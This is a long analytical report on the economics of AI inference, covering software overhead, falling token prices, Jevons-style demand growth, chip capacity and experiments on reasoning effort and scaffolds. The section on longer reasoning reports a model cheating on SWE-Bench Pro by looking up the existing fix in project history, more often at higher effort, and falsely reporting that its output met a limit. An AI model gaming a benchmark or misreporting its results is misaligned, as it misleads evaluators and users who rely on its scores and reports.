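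Algorithmic progress is uneven. According to a post by the Computing Community Consortium (2024) on Thompson's research, 43% of algorithm families improved faster than Moore's law on very large problems, while more than half had barely improved since the first algorithm appeared. Machine learning is among the areas that have improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Revisiting Algorithmic Progress* estimated that better image-recognition algorithms had the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months, with a plausible range of 4 to 25 months.

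Jim Blinn, a pioneer of computer graphics, observed that the time needed to render an image stays constant as technology advances. His law sounds like Wirth's, but the cause is different. *A Brief History of Physically Based Rendering* explains that artists use faster computers to make more complex scenes with more realistic light, and seldom to make the old scenes more quickly. In 1986, a small picture of two spheres took seven hours to render on a computer that had cost about $280,000. Film studios later used the same basic method, which simulates the paths of light, for whole movies.

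Some of that power also replaced human work. Simulating light directly meant that artists no longer had to adjust shadows by hand, so graphics studios, like Prechelt's script writers, used more computing power to save people's time. Nobody seems to expect the demand to run out soon. In SIGGRAPH's *Do We Have Enough Shaders?*, a writer recalls asking Blinn whether there was a limit, and Blinn answered, "Well, of course, but you and I won't find it."

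Forecasters and film studios used up the added power of faster computers as fully as Windows did. But most of it went into better forecasts and images, so there was less overhead to remove later.

### When good enough is enough

Larus's account of programmers' habits suggests why overhead grew so much more in office software. Programmers usually put off tuning until a program is nearly finished, and skip it if the program already runs acceptably on an ordinary machine. Suppose users will accept a delay of half a second, and the leanest version of a program needs a tenth of a second. The program can then do up to five times the necessary computation. On a machine ten times faster, the lean version needs a hundredth of a second, so the program can do up to 50 times the necessary computation. Overhead can therefore rise from 80% to 98% of the program's computation without users noticing.

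Overhead absorbs a faster computer's power only if the task stays the same and writing leaner code takes effort that someone would rather spend elsewhere. It should therefore absorb the most where performance is already good enough and programmers' time is scarce. Extra accuracy is always worth something to a weather service, so it has a reason to tune its code even after buying a faster computer. Larus noted that programmers of scientific software and games worked hard to get the most out of their hardware.

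What counts as good enough can also change when people start measuring. Luu reports that terminal programmers had worked mainly on how much text their software could process per second, because public tests measured that. After he published tests of delay, some of them found delays they could remove.

In AI, whether performance is good enough depends on the task. A person who wants an email reworded may be satisfied with an old model, so a cheaper model leaves room for unnecessary reasoning and checks. A company using an agent to find a subtle fault in a large program may still get better results from more computing power, as a weather service does. Programmers' time is scarce in AI companies too, and people building a new scaffold face the same pressure to be first that Wirth described. But coding agents can do some of the tuning themselves, so leaner software costs less to produce than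 it did in the 1990s.

AI also differs from the personal computer in who pays for the waste. When Microsoft made Windows slower, its customers bought the new processors. AI developers mostly run their models on computers they own or rent, so they pay for inefficient serving software themselves. Larus made this point about online services, where he noted that each new generation of processors halves the number of machines needed for a fixed amount of work, and the saving goes to the company running the service.

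The incentive to cut overhead is weaker for the scaffolds that customers build. A developer that charges by the token earns revenue from a customer's unnecessary tokens, and the customer may not bother to remove them if the bill is small compared with an engineer's salary. If the history of computing is a guide, overhead should be smallest in the software that serves the models and largest in scaffolds for routine tasks, where the results are already good enough and the bills are small.

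## Market data: AI prices, usage and spending

Records of prices and use are clearer for AI than they were for office software. Developers post a price per million tokens for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' programs send requests to a model. OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many competing developers, publishes how many tokens its customers use. Researchers have used these records to measure how fast AI gets cheaper, and their estimates range from 1.7-fold to 13-fold a year.

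### Pricing a product that keeps improving

The simplest price index, called a matched-model index, compares each product's price this month with its price last month. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses one for software. It misses most of what happens to AI prices, because developers seldom change the price of a model already on sale. Suppose a model that scores 50% on some test costs $2 per million tokens, and one that scores 70% costs $8. A year later, a rival releases a model that scores 70% and costs $2, while the older models keep their prices. Buyers can now get the 70% score for a quarter of the earlier price, but a matched-model index shows no change.

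A *hedonic* index does pick up the new model. The economist collects the prices and capabilities of all the models on sale and fits an equation such as

log(price) = a + b × capability

where b measures how steeply price rises with capability, and a takes a different value each month. If a falls, a model of given capability has become cheaper, whether developers cut prices or released better models at the old ones.

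*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) calculates a matched-model index and a hedonic index from the same archive of posted prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell about 7% a year and the hedonic index fell about 40% a year. The average posted price rose slightly over the same period, so the entire decline in the hedonic index came from better models.

A hedonic index is weakest in its measure of capability, which Zhu estimated from scores on 64 benchmarks. If a benchmark's questions leak into training data, newer models look more capable than they are and the index falls too fast. Zhu found possible signs of leakage in six of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it made the estimated price fall much smaller under two of the three statistical treatments. The index depends on the size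 of the capability gaps between models, which is harder to measure than their order. Even leaving leakage aside, Zhu's 95% interval for the price fall runs from 10% to 59% a year.

### Why the estimates differ

Roodman and Bye's estimate of 13-fold a year comes from tracking the cheapest way to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks. This measures what a well-informed buyer could save, while Zhu's index also includes models that are poor value.

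The estimate of 5- to 10-fold price declines in *The Price of Progress* leaves out every model that an earlier one beat on both price and score. Including those models made the declines smaller by almost a factor of two. According to the paper, developers may have designed the excluded models for something else, such as speed.

The rate at which prices fall depends even more on the level of performance. In the same study, the price of achieving the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond, the science exam, fell 31-fold a year, while the price for the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. Roodman and Bye found that the price of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Prices also fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold). A study that tracks many recently reached scores in mathematics will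 therefore report a much faster fall than one that tracks chess scores first reached years ago.

The studies also cover different years. Roodman and Bye's data go back to 2023, while Zhu's main estimate starts in 2025. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when developers released several cheap and capable models. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall, although the data are too noisy to rule out a fall of up to 17%.

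Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, weighted each model by how much OpenRouter's customers used it. In the rewritten December version, they estimate that the price of a token of fixed quality fell 71% a year, or about 3.5-fold annually, from February 2024 to October 2026. Their measure of quality includes speed and the length of text a model can handle. The usage-weighted prices of models already on sale rose about 11% a year because Google and DeepSeek each ended a promotional price on a popular model.

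| Study | What it prices | Models included | Yearly fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roodman and Bye | A fixed benchmark score | The cheapest that reaches it | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | A benchmark run at a fixed score | Those that no earlier model beats on both price and score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhang and Zhang | A token of fixed quality | Paid models on OpenRouter, weighted by use | 3.5-fold |
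| Zhu | A token of fixed capability | All benchmarked models on sale | 1.7-fold |

The upper two rows show the price of a result, and the lower two show the price per token. A new model may reach an old score with fewer tokens, so the price of the result falls faster than the price per token. A model may also have cheap tokens but need more of them. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. But Zhu had only one count of tokens per task, from the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so this analysis does not test the 13-fold figure.

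Prices could also fall because investors cover part of the cost. Nils Lehr raised this objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, pointing out that AI companies make large losses. But the losses do not seem to come from selling tokens below the cost of producing them. Zhang and Zhang use a median gross margin of 73%, and Epoch AI guesses about 50% for OpenAI's models. Subscriptions may still be subsidized, but none of the four studies measures this.

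### What buyers did with the saving

Zhang and Zhang also found that the average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token fell 17% a year, while the price of getting the same quality fell 71% a year. Measured in logarithms, so that successive percentage changes add up, customers took about 15% of the gain as cheaper tokens and 85% as better models.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar market in data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence, yet many customers kept buying the closed ones. According to a later version of the study, quoted in the newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

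These upgrades probably used up computing power as well as money. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. If developers' profit margins stayed the same, a token whose price fell 17% would use about 24% more chip capacity than a year earlier (0.83 × 1.49 = 1.24). If margins rose, the increase is smaller.

Evaluators spent their savings in much the same way. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or risen, even though the cost of reaching any given score had fallen sharply. Newer models are larger, write longer reasoning and get higher scores. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, the average cost was roughly constant, but a full run cost thousands of dollars for some models.

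Customers on OpenRouter also adopt new models quickly, so efficiency gains in new models soon reach users there. A leading new model typically becomes one of an application's ten most-used models within about a week of reaching the platform. A leading model still on sale after a year has typically lost about 91% of its share of tokens, mostly to newer rivals. Zhang and Zhang expect companies with long contracts to switch more slowly.

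### Tokens and spending

OpenRouter's customers used 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, according to Zhang and Zhang. Weekly usage grew nearly 14,000-fold in 32 months, or about 35-fold a year.

OpenRouter is a small, atypical part of the market. Google said in spring 2026 that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, or over 700 trillion a week, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all providers, or about 3,000 trillion a week. Both totals had grown about tenfold in a year. They include the text that models read as well as what they write, and they count every token equally, whether it belongs to a small model's search summary or a large model's long proof.

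Spending has grown more slowly than token use. Judging by Zhang and Zhang's figures, paid revenue on OpenRouter grew 10- to 30-fold a year, while revenue grew about threefold at OpenAI and 4.5-fold at Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's computing spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that investment by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

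The price of a fixed result from AI is falling, while token use and total spending are rising. By some measures, token use is rising faster than the price is falling. Jevons described a similar pattern in the Scottish iron industry, where total coal use rose as furnaces became more efficient.

### Is the price elasticity above 1?

Whether cheaper AI causes backfire depends largely on whether the price elasticity of demand is above 1. One might try to estimate it by dividing the growth in use by the fall in price, both in logarithms. For OpenRouter, this gives 19 using the average price paid, 2.9 using Zhang and Zhang's hedonic index, and 1.4 using the 13-fold fall. The result is negative using the prices of existing models, which rose.

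A better price index would not solve the problem, because token use would have grown even at constant prices. People were learning what AI could do, and new models could do things that no earlier model could do at any price. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. We do not know how much OpenRouter would have grown without cheaper tokens, and the estimated elasticity depends heavily on the answer. The table uses the hedonic index:

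| Yearly growth at constant prices | Growth left for lower prices to explain | Implied elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35-fold | 2.9 |
| 5-fold | 7-fold | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.0 |
| 20-fold | 1.8-fold | 0.5 |

Backfire and a large net saving are both compatible with the same 35-fold growth.

A better estimate of how customers respond to prices requires a price change unrelated to quality or fashion. Zhang and Zhang hoped to find one in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released models at about a tenth of its rivals' prices. But the rivals barely changed their posted prices, so Zhang and Zhang could learn little about how customers respond to a price cut. Their statistical test gave similar results in every other eight-week period they tried, which suggests that it detected lasting differences between cheap and expensive models.

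Demirer and colleagues provide the most relevant estimate. They put the short-run elasticity "just above one" and conclude that there is limited scope for a Jevons paradox, though they call the estimate preliminary. If the elasticity is 1.1, a tenfold efficiency gain raises the use of computing power by 26%, which narrowly meets the strict definition of backfire. If it is 0.95, a small change for an estimate of this kind, use falls by 11%. In both cases, nearly all of the potential saving disappears.

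Zhang and Zhang's own estimates, which run from 0.69 to about 2, measure the percentage by which a single model's market share falls when its price rises by one percent. Most of the customers it loses switch to a rival and keep using computing power there. If every developer raised prices at once, there would be no cheaper rival to switch to, so demand for AI as a whole should respond less than demand for one model. The lowest estimate is also hard to reconcile with how companies set prices, because a company whose own elasticity is below 1 could earn more by raising its price, even though it would sell fewer tokens. Zhang and Zhang think this estimate is too low because their data leave out some advantages of expensive models.

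Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, reports that some new models mostly attracted new users to OpenRouter, while others took users from competing models, and that many applications used several models at once. Researchers who follow one popular new model can easily mistake customers who switched for new demand.

The long-run elasticity may be higher, because companies need time to redesign their software around cheaper tokens. The January 2026 version of Zhang and Zhang's paper based its "structural Jevons paradox" on this kind of redesign. In their model, a software company chooses how elaborate to make its AI agent. When tokens are expensive, the best design calls the model once and uses the answer. Below some price, adding repeated reasoning, longer memory and outside tools becomes worthwhile, and the number of tokens used per request jumps. Total use of computing power then rises, even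 though each token requires less of it.

Zhang and Zhang proved this result under stated conditions. Their simulations contained the same mechanism, so they could not test whether real companies behave this way. Still, the argument is a good reason not to treat the short-run estimate as final. Studies of drivers' fuel use found a long-run response more than twice the short-run one, even though a driver can't redesign a journey to use a hundred times as much fuel.

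### How many tokens the world's chips could produce

If demand outgrows supply, chips should be scarce whatever the elasticity. In May 2026, Epoch AI published a model estimating how much the world's Blackwell chips could produce. There were about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, in racks of 72 chips, and that each user received at least 35 tokens a second.

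A request has two stages. The chips read all of the user's text at once, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. They then write the answer one token at a time, and for each token they have to fetch the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory again. A rack can fetch the parameters once and use them for many users, so Epoch AI worked out how long a rack needs to serve B users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000:

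arithmetic time = 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory time = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Good serving software does the arithmetic and memory access at the same time, so the total time is the longer of the two. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and the memory access takes 919. The rack's arithmetic circuits are therefore busy only 16% of the time, and the operator could add users at almost no cost. The two times are equal at about 870 users, and beyond that point more users only make everyone wait longer. A data center can therefore have spare capacity even when every chip is serving customers.

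Real systems are less efficient than these equations suggest. Epoch AI adjusted the model to match 111 test runs, after adding speculative decoding, and the estimated output of a rack fell from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. For all Blackwell chips together, the results were:

| Tokens read and written per request | Output tokens per second |
| --- | --- |
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
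| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

The longest requests have 16 times as much input as the shortest but reduce output by a factor of 40, because the arithmetic for relating each token to all the others grows with the square of the length.

Epoch AI estimates that programmers might want 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. It took usage rates based on reports from two companies and applied them to the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which works out to about a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, enough to buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi.

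Demand for AI is growing faster than chip capacity, which suggests a shortage is coming. Demand is rising about tenfold a year, while the arithmetic capacity of the world's chips is rising 3.4-fold and their memory speed 4.1-fold. In the long run the slower of these two sets the limit, leaving a gap of 2.9-fold a year (10 ÷ 3.4), or nearly ninefold over two years. Serving software that produced 50% more tokens per chip, combined with a shift to models half the size, would cover the gap for one year. Operators could also use idle capacity. If none of this happened, prices would have to rise until customers wanted less.

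The gap is smaller when measured with Epoch AI's November index, which accounts for memory and the connections between chips. If capacity for running agents grows 4.6-fold in a year and demand grows tenfold, a 2.2-fold gap remains.

### Shortage and slack in 2026

Actual traffic was still far below the chips' capacity as estimated in Epoch AI's model. The estimated world total of 5 billion tokens a second includes both input and output. If people send eight tokens for each one they receive, about 560 million of those tokens are output, less than 3% of the 20 billion a second that Blackwell chips could produce. With the longest requests, the share is about 8%.

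This does not mean that more than 90% of the chips were idle. Many leading models are probably larger than Kimi, and developers also need chips for training and research. Suppose the average token costs five times as much to produce as one from Kimi, demand at the busiest hour is twice the average, and only half the chips serve customers. Then 3% becomes nearly 60% at the busiest hour. These multipliers are only illustrative, but the date of a shortage depends heavily on them. If the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold a year, capacity that is 60% full runs out in about six months, while capacity that is 3% full lasts more than three years.

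Kimi's pricing is another sign that real chips produce less than the model predicts. At 400,000 tokens a second per rack, each chip would produce about 20 million tokens an hour. At Kimi's list price of $4 per million output tokens, that would earn $80 an hour, enough to cover a chip's price of tens of thousands of dollars within weeks. Yet Epoch AI guesses that Kimi's developer sells it close to cost. The developer may use older chips, or its racks may serve far fewer users than is ideal. In the second case, some of the missing output is spare capacity on machines that appear to be in full use.

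The market showed several signs of shortage in 2026. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours, Epoch AI found in November that chip demand still exceeded supply, and Zhu's index stopped falling in the first half of the year. The price evidence is weak because half a year of noisy data is too little to tell a shortage from a gap between major releases. Hourly chip rents would be a better guide, since token prices also reflect model quality and the developer's margin.

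A company can be short of chips at peak hours and still have idle chips at night. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that nobody can store or resell tokens, so an hour of unused chip time is lost. If a company buys enough chips for its busiest hour and average demand is 60% of that peak, 40% of its capacity is free on average. It can use this spare capacity for training or for work that can wait, but it can't save it for a sudden expansion.

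There may also be slack outside the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that the top AI developers do not use much of the world's AI computing power, although OpenAI's share was growing in 2025. Cloud companies, smaller developers and other businesses hold the rest. Ownership figures do not measure how heavily those chips are used, and a leading developer would have to rent or buy them before they could contribute to a jump.

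The case against a large pool of idle hardware is fairly good for the leading developers and weaker for everyone else. The leading developers' spending on computing is growing three- to fourfold a year, which would be odd if many of their existing chips were idle. However, a company may buy chips early to secure its supply.

Waste is much harder to see in market data. Customers presumably expect the tokens they buy to be worth the price, but the person using the tokens often isn't the one paying for them. Meta's employees used an average of about 700 million tokens each in a month, at their employer's expense. If a third of such tokens would have produced the same software, the other two thirds still count as demand in the data, keep chips busy and hold prices up. Removing them would cover the 2.9-fold gap for a year without any new chips.

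## Controlled comparisons: what extra tokens, agents and checks buy

Experiments can show more directly than market data how many tokens a task needs. Researchers give a model the same tasks while varying the amount of reasoning, the scaffold or the number of attempts, then compare the results with the cost.

### A test for waste

Suppose a plain attempt at a task costs one unit and succeeds half the time, so each success costs two units. A more elaborate scaffold costs four units per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time. Its successes cost 6.7 units each on average, which sounds tolerable, but the plain attempt would have solved most of those tasks anyway. On 100 tasks the scaffold costs 300 units more and solves ten more tasks:

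cost of an extra success = extra cost per attempt ÷ rise in success rate = (4 − 1) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5) = 30 units

If a unit costs ten cents, an extra success costs $3. That is trivial for fixing a fault that is holding up a software release, but far too much for sorting an email.

The scaffold's extra usage also has to be compared with what other methods would use to solve the same ten tasks. If the plain attempt fails only through bad luck, making a second plain attempt after each failure would raise success to 75% and use an average of 1.5 units per task, provided someone can tell which attempts failed. But if the plain attempt always fails on those ten tasks, and no method that uses fewer units solves them, the scaffold's work on them is not overhead. Its work on the 50 tasks that the plain attempt can solve is still overhead, because the scaffold uses 200 units on them and the plain attempt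 uses 50. This overhead is hard to avoid because nobody knows beforehand which tasks are easy.

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024), an early call for researchers to report cost alongside accuracy, adds a stricter comparison. A buyer can split tasks at random between a cheap agent and an expensive one, and the split determines the average cost and success rate. Suppose another agent costs ten units per task and succeeds 90% of the time. Giving it one-third of the tasks and leaving the rest to the plain attempt costs four units per task on average and solves 63%. The four-unit scaffold solves only 60%, so the mixture is the better choice, even though neither of its two agents is both cheaper and more accurate than the scaffold.

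*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) recorded the cost of 21,730 agent runs with nine models. On a test of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27%, while GPT-5 scored 30% at about five times the cost. o4-mini averaged one success per 3.7 attempts, and each extra success gained by using GPT-5 instead cost as much as 133 o4-mini attempts. The three-point gap could also be due to chance, in which case the extra spending did not improve accuracy.

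### Longer reasoning

Many models let customers choose a level of *reasoning effort*. At higher levels, the model writes more intermediate reasoning before each answer or action. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) varied this setting on eight models while keeping the tasks, prompts and scaffolds fixed.

Comparing only the tasks that a model solved at every effort setting isolates the waste. On these tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For two OpenAI models and one Anthropic model working as agents, the reported multiples were between 2.5 and 5.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol went from $0.27 to $1.24 per task on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems. Higher settings multiplied spending on easy tasks as well as hard ones.

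Some of the extra money went to checking. On text-terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, it averaged 6.6 verification steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. More checks did not always catch the error that mattered. GPT-5.6-sol passed one task at low effort, but in the high-effort run it reported that its output met a numerical limit when the grader found that it did not.

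Higher effort also made cheating more common. The original SWE-Bench Pro includes each project's history, which can contain the real fix. GPT-5.6-sol looked up the fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77% to 59%. The SWE-Bench Pro costs above come from the original version, so they partly reflect time spent looking for the existing fix.

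Sun and colleagues compare reasoning effort to what economists call a credence good. A car owner can see that the car runs again but not whether it needed every repair on the bill. Likewise, a customer can see that an agent succeeded but not whether a cheaper setting would have succeeded too.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents gain from effort on harder tasks by putting them through 100 simulated workdays, with other language models playing their colleagues. The work itself is easy, but the agent has to know things like not to offer an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager agrees. It passes only if it meets every requirement. Each model attempted each task three times per setting. The last two columns show the results of the test for waste for five of the nine models that ran at two settings.

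| Model | Cost per run, low to highest effort | Success rate | Cost per success at low effort | Cost per extra success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $1.01 to $1.38 | 48% to 55% | $2.10 | $5 |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $0.33 to $2.55 | 20% to 47% | $1.60 | $8 |
| Astra 6.2 (OpenAI) | $0.43 to $2.28 | 55% to 68% | $0.80 | $14 |
| Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $1.05 to $7.54 | 49% to 57% | $2.20 | $75 |
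| Astra 6 (OpenAI) | $1.70 to $7.33 | 44% to 50% | $3.90 | $89 |

Only the gains for Opus 5.5 and Astra 6.2 are too large to attribute to chance, so the last column is very rough for the other three. Even $89 may be a good price for a workday done properly if there is no cheaper way to get it.

Astra 6.2 at low effort solves more tasks than Opus at maximum effort, for about a sixth of the price. It averages six reasoning tokens per run, compared with about 43,000 for Opus. Opus's extra successes cost only $8 each, but reasoning that is useful in one model can be overhead once a better model is available.

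The benefit also depends on the kind of mistake. At higher effort, agents missed required actions 30% less often, but took forbidden actions only 10% less often.

Other experiments differ on how often higher effort helps. Kapoor and colleagues found that it failed to raise accuracy in most of their comparisons, which used models from 2025 and earlier. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday tasks, the highest effort setting beat the lowest for 18 of 19 newer models. Averaged over its effort settings, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 58.8% of attempts at $0.56 each. At its highest setting, it succeeded in 66.4% at $0.77 each, which works out to less than $3 per extra success. Newer models may make better use of long reasoning, but the two studies also used different tasks, so their results do not prove this.

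### Logarithmic returns

As a model reasons for longer, each extra success usually takes more tokens. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model that he assumed it was built on. The reasoning model scored 34 points higher on difficult mathematics problems, but only six points higher when both models used the same number of tokens. The other 28 points came from reasoning up to 30 times as long, so each extra solved problem took as many tokens as about 100 short attempts (29 ÷ 0.28). Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on the science exam GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock mathematics competition.

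On developers' charts of such results, the score often rises in a straight line. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, Ord points out that the cost axis on these charts is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by the same factor. In the mathematics example, every tenfold increase in tokens adds about 19 points. On an ordinary axis, the curve would flatten quickly and run off the page.

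A model that makes repeated attempts produces much the same line if someone picks out its best answer. Suppose the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt varies widely, with as many problems near one in 100 as near one in ten. It needs ten attempts to solve most of the one-in-ten problems and 100 to solve most of the others. Ord guessed that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did better than such brute force, but the published chart could not confirm this.

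Developers can therefore absorb large efficiency gains, much as weather forecasters did with faster computers. With a tenfold gain, a developer could match its previous mathematics score at a tenth of the cost, or spend the same amount and score about 19 points higher.

Ord's most striking example was OpenAI's o3, which at its high setting cost about $3,000 per task to solve puzzles that a person would do for $3. He estimated that costs fall about fourfold a year, so o3's result would take about five years to become economical. Ord (2025) responded to predictions that the price would soon fall by pointing out that the cost estimate for the low setting had risen from $20 to $200. He presumed the high setting now cost $30,000.

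His rate of decline looks too slow in hindsight. At Roodman and Bye's rate of 13-fold a year, a thousandfold gap closes in 2.7 years and a ten-thousandfold gap in 3.6. At that rate, many people will be able to afford a solution within a few years of it being expensive.

Spending more on a query can also be worth the money immediately. *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that logarithmic returns probably limit widespread use, but suggests that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The author was unsure whether such thresholds exist. If they do, the economics are very different from customer service, because someone has to pay for a discovery only once.

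In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ben West raised the possibility that the value of AI's work is growing as fast as its cost. A task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much to the person who delegates it. West pointed to OpenAI's charts, in which revenue and computing power both tripled each year. Ord replied that the causation could run the other way, with growing revenue letting OpenAI buy more computing power. The charts fit both explanations. A controlled comparison can measure what an extra success costs, but not what it is worth, because that depends on the buyer.

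### Repeated attempts and votes

A model can also use extra tokens to make several separate attempts. If each has an independent chance p of success, and a reliable check can pick out a correct answer, the chance that N attempts succeed is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. A programmer may be able to identify a successful one with automated tests, but someone asking for business advice has no such check.

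When answers can't be checked, the usual substitute is a majority vote among several attempts. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is independently right 60% of the time. A vote of three is right 64.8% of the time, a gain of 4.8 points for triple the attempts, or about 42 extra attempts per additional correct answer. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers accuracy to 35%. Voting does better when wrong answers differ from one another, but Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, note that its gains have often been too small to justify the extra compute.

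A model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, so extra attempts help less than they would if they were independent. In *CoworkerBench*, Astra 6.2 at its highest effort solved 68% of tasks in a single run and 84% at least once in three runs. Independent attempts with the same success rate would have reached 97%. Running the best two or three models once each was not significantly better than running the best model two or three times.

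Three cheap attempts can match one expensive attempt. Three low-effort runs of Astra 6.2 cost $1.29 in total, and at least one of them succeeded on about 70% of tasks. A single maximum-effort run cost $2.28 and succeeded on 68%. But an employer would have to identify the successful run to benefit, and an agent doing real work cannot repeat a workday after it has sent emails.

Picking the right run is hard. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade runs without seeing the tasks' requirements, four missed more than half of the failures. A company that pays for a second model to review the first one's work may therefore still miss most mistakes.

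Where a reliable check exists, it can remove a good deal of overhead. Sun and colleagues tested a rule that starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if the first attempt fails the check. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, for every model on every test. Counting both attempts, the median saving was 25% on competition mathematics, 42% on GPQA Diamond and 16% on the corrected software problems. On the terminal tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83% to 89% and its cost fell 17%, but costs rose for four of the eight models.

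The comparison somewhat favors the rule because it allows a second attempt, unlike a fixed setting. But a model without a check cannot make the same saving by estimating difficulty beforehand. When Sun and colleagues let models choose their effort from the task description, the choices were not consistently better than random ones.

### Tools, scaffolds and helper agents

Tools multiply tokens because an agent has to process its history again each time it acts. Suppose its instructions and tool descriptions take P tokens and each step adds another a tokens. Over n steps it reads

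n × P + a × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adds 1,000 tokens per step reads a total of 255,000 tokens in 15 steps and 658,000 in 28, because it rereads the instructions and all earlier steps each time. Sun and colleagues measured a similar increase for GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro tasks that it solved at every effort setting. Higher effort raised the average number of steps from 15 to 28 and the charge for input tokens from $0.17 to $0.60.

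Turning off reasoning can therefore raise the total cost. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna took an average of 21.5 steps to solve tasks that it solved in 5.4 steps at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much because it had to do much more rereading.

Cooperating agents also have to read one another's messages. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the tokens this takes communication tokens and counts them separately from the tokens each agent uses to plan and act. If every agent sends a 1,000-token message to all the others, three agents read 6,000 tokens in total and ten agents read 90,000.

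Adding agents can help only by dividing the work or catching mistakes. Barres and colleagues tested this with Devin, a commercial coding agent, running Opus 5.5. It solved 35.0% of the workday tasks alone and 33.8% when it could hand work to a second agent, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the tasks mainly tested judgment about colleagues, and the second agent was a coding model, so it had little to contribute. A large software project that splits into independent parts would be a fairer test of cooperation.

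Scaffolds can also differ greatly in cost without an obvious difference in results. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) compared two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. The median cost per run was $0.60 for Codex and $4.19 for Claude Code, but the quality of their work was comparable. The agents also use different models, so the scaffold may explain only part of the sevenfold gap. Comparing runs of the same agent avoids this problem, and those runs also showed no consistent link between higher spending and better results, though one task was a clear exception. Raising the reasoning effort mostly increased resource use.

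### Long prompts

A long prompt makes every token the model writes afterwards cost more. The model stores a representation of everything it has read and must fetch that representation from memory for each new token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates this cost for Mistral Large 2, which stores about 360 kilobytes for each token it has read. After a 100,000-token prompt, it must fetch 36 gigabytes for each token it writes. On Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour, the fetching alone costs about $6 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much, so the same prompt adds about $1. Descriptions of unused tools in an agent's prompt add to this cost too.

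Shortening a prompt can increase total energy use if the model responds with a longer answer. Johnson (2026), in *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, removed 30–70% of the tokens from prompts for programming, mathematics and general knowledge tests. With 70% removed, DeepSeek-Chat's average answer grew from 21 tokens to 798, and its estimated energy use rose 22-fold. For GPT-4o-mini, the change in energy use ranged from a 26% fall to a 22% rise. Johnson estimates energy use by counting each output token as four input tokens. By this measure, cutting 700 tokens from a 1,000-token prompt saves 700 units, but 777 extra output tokens add about 3,100.

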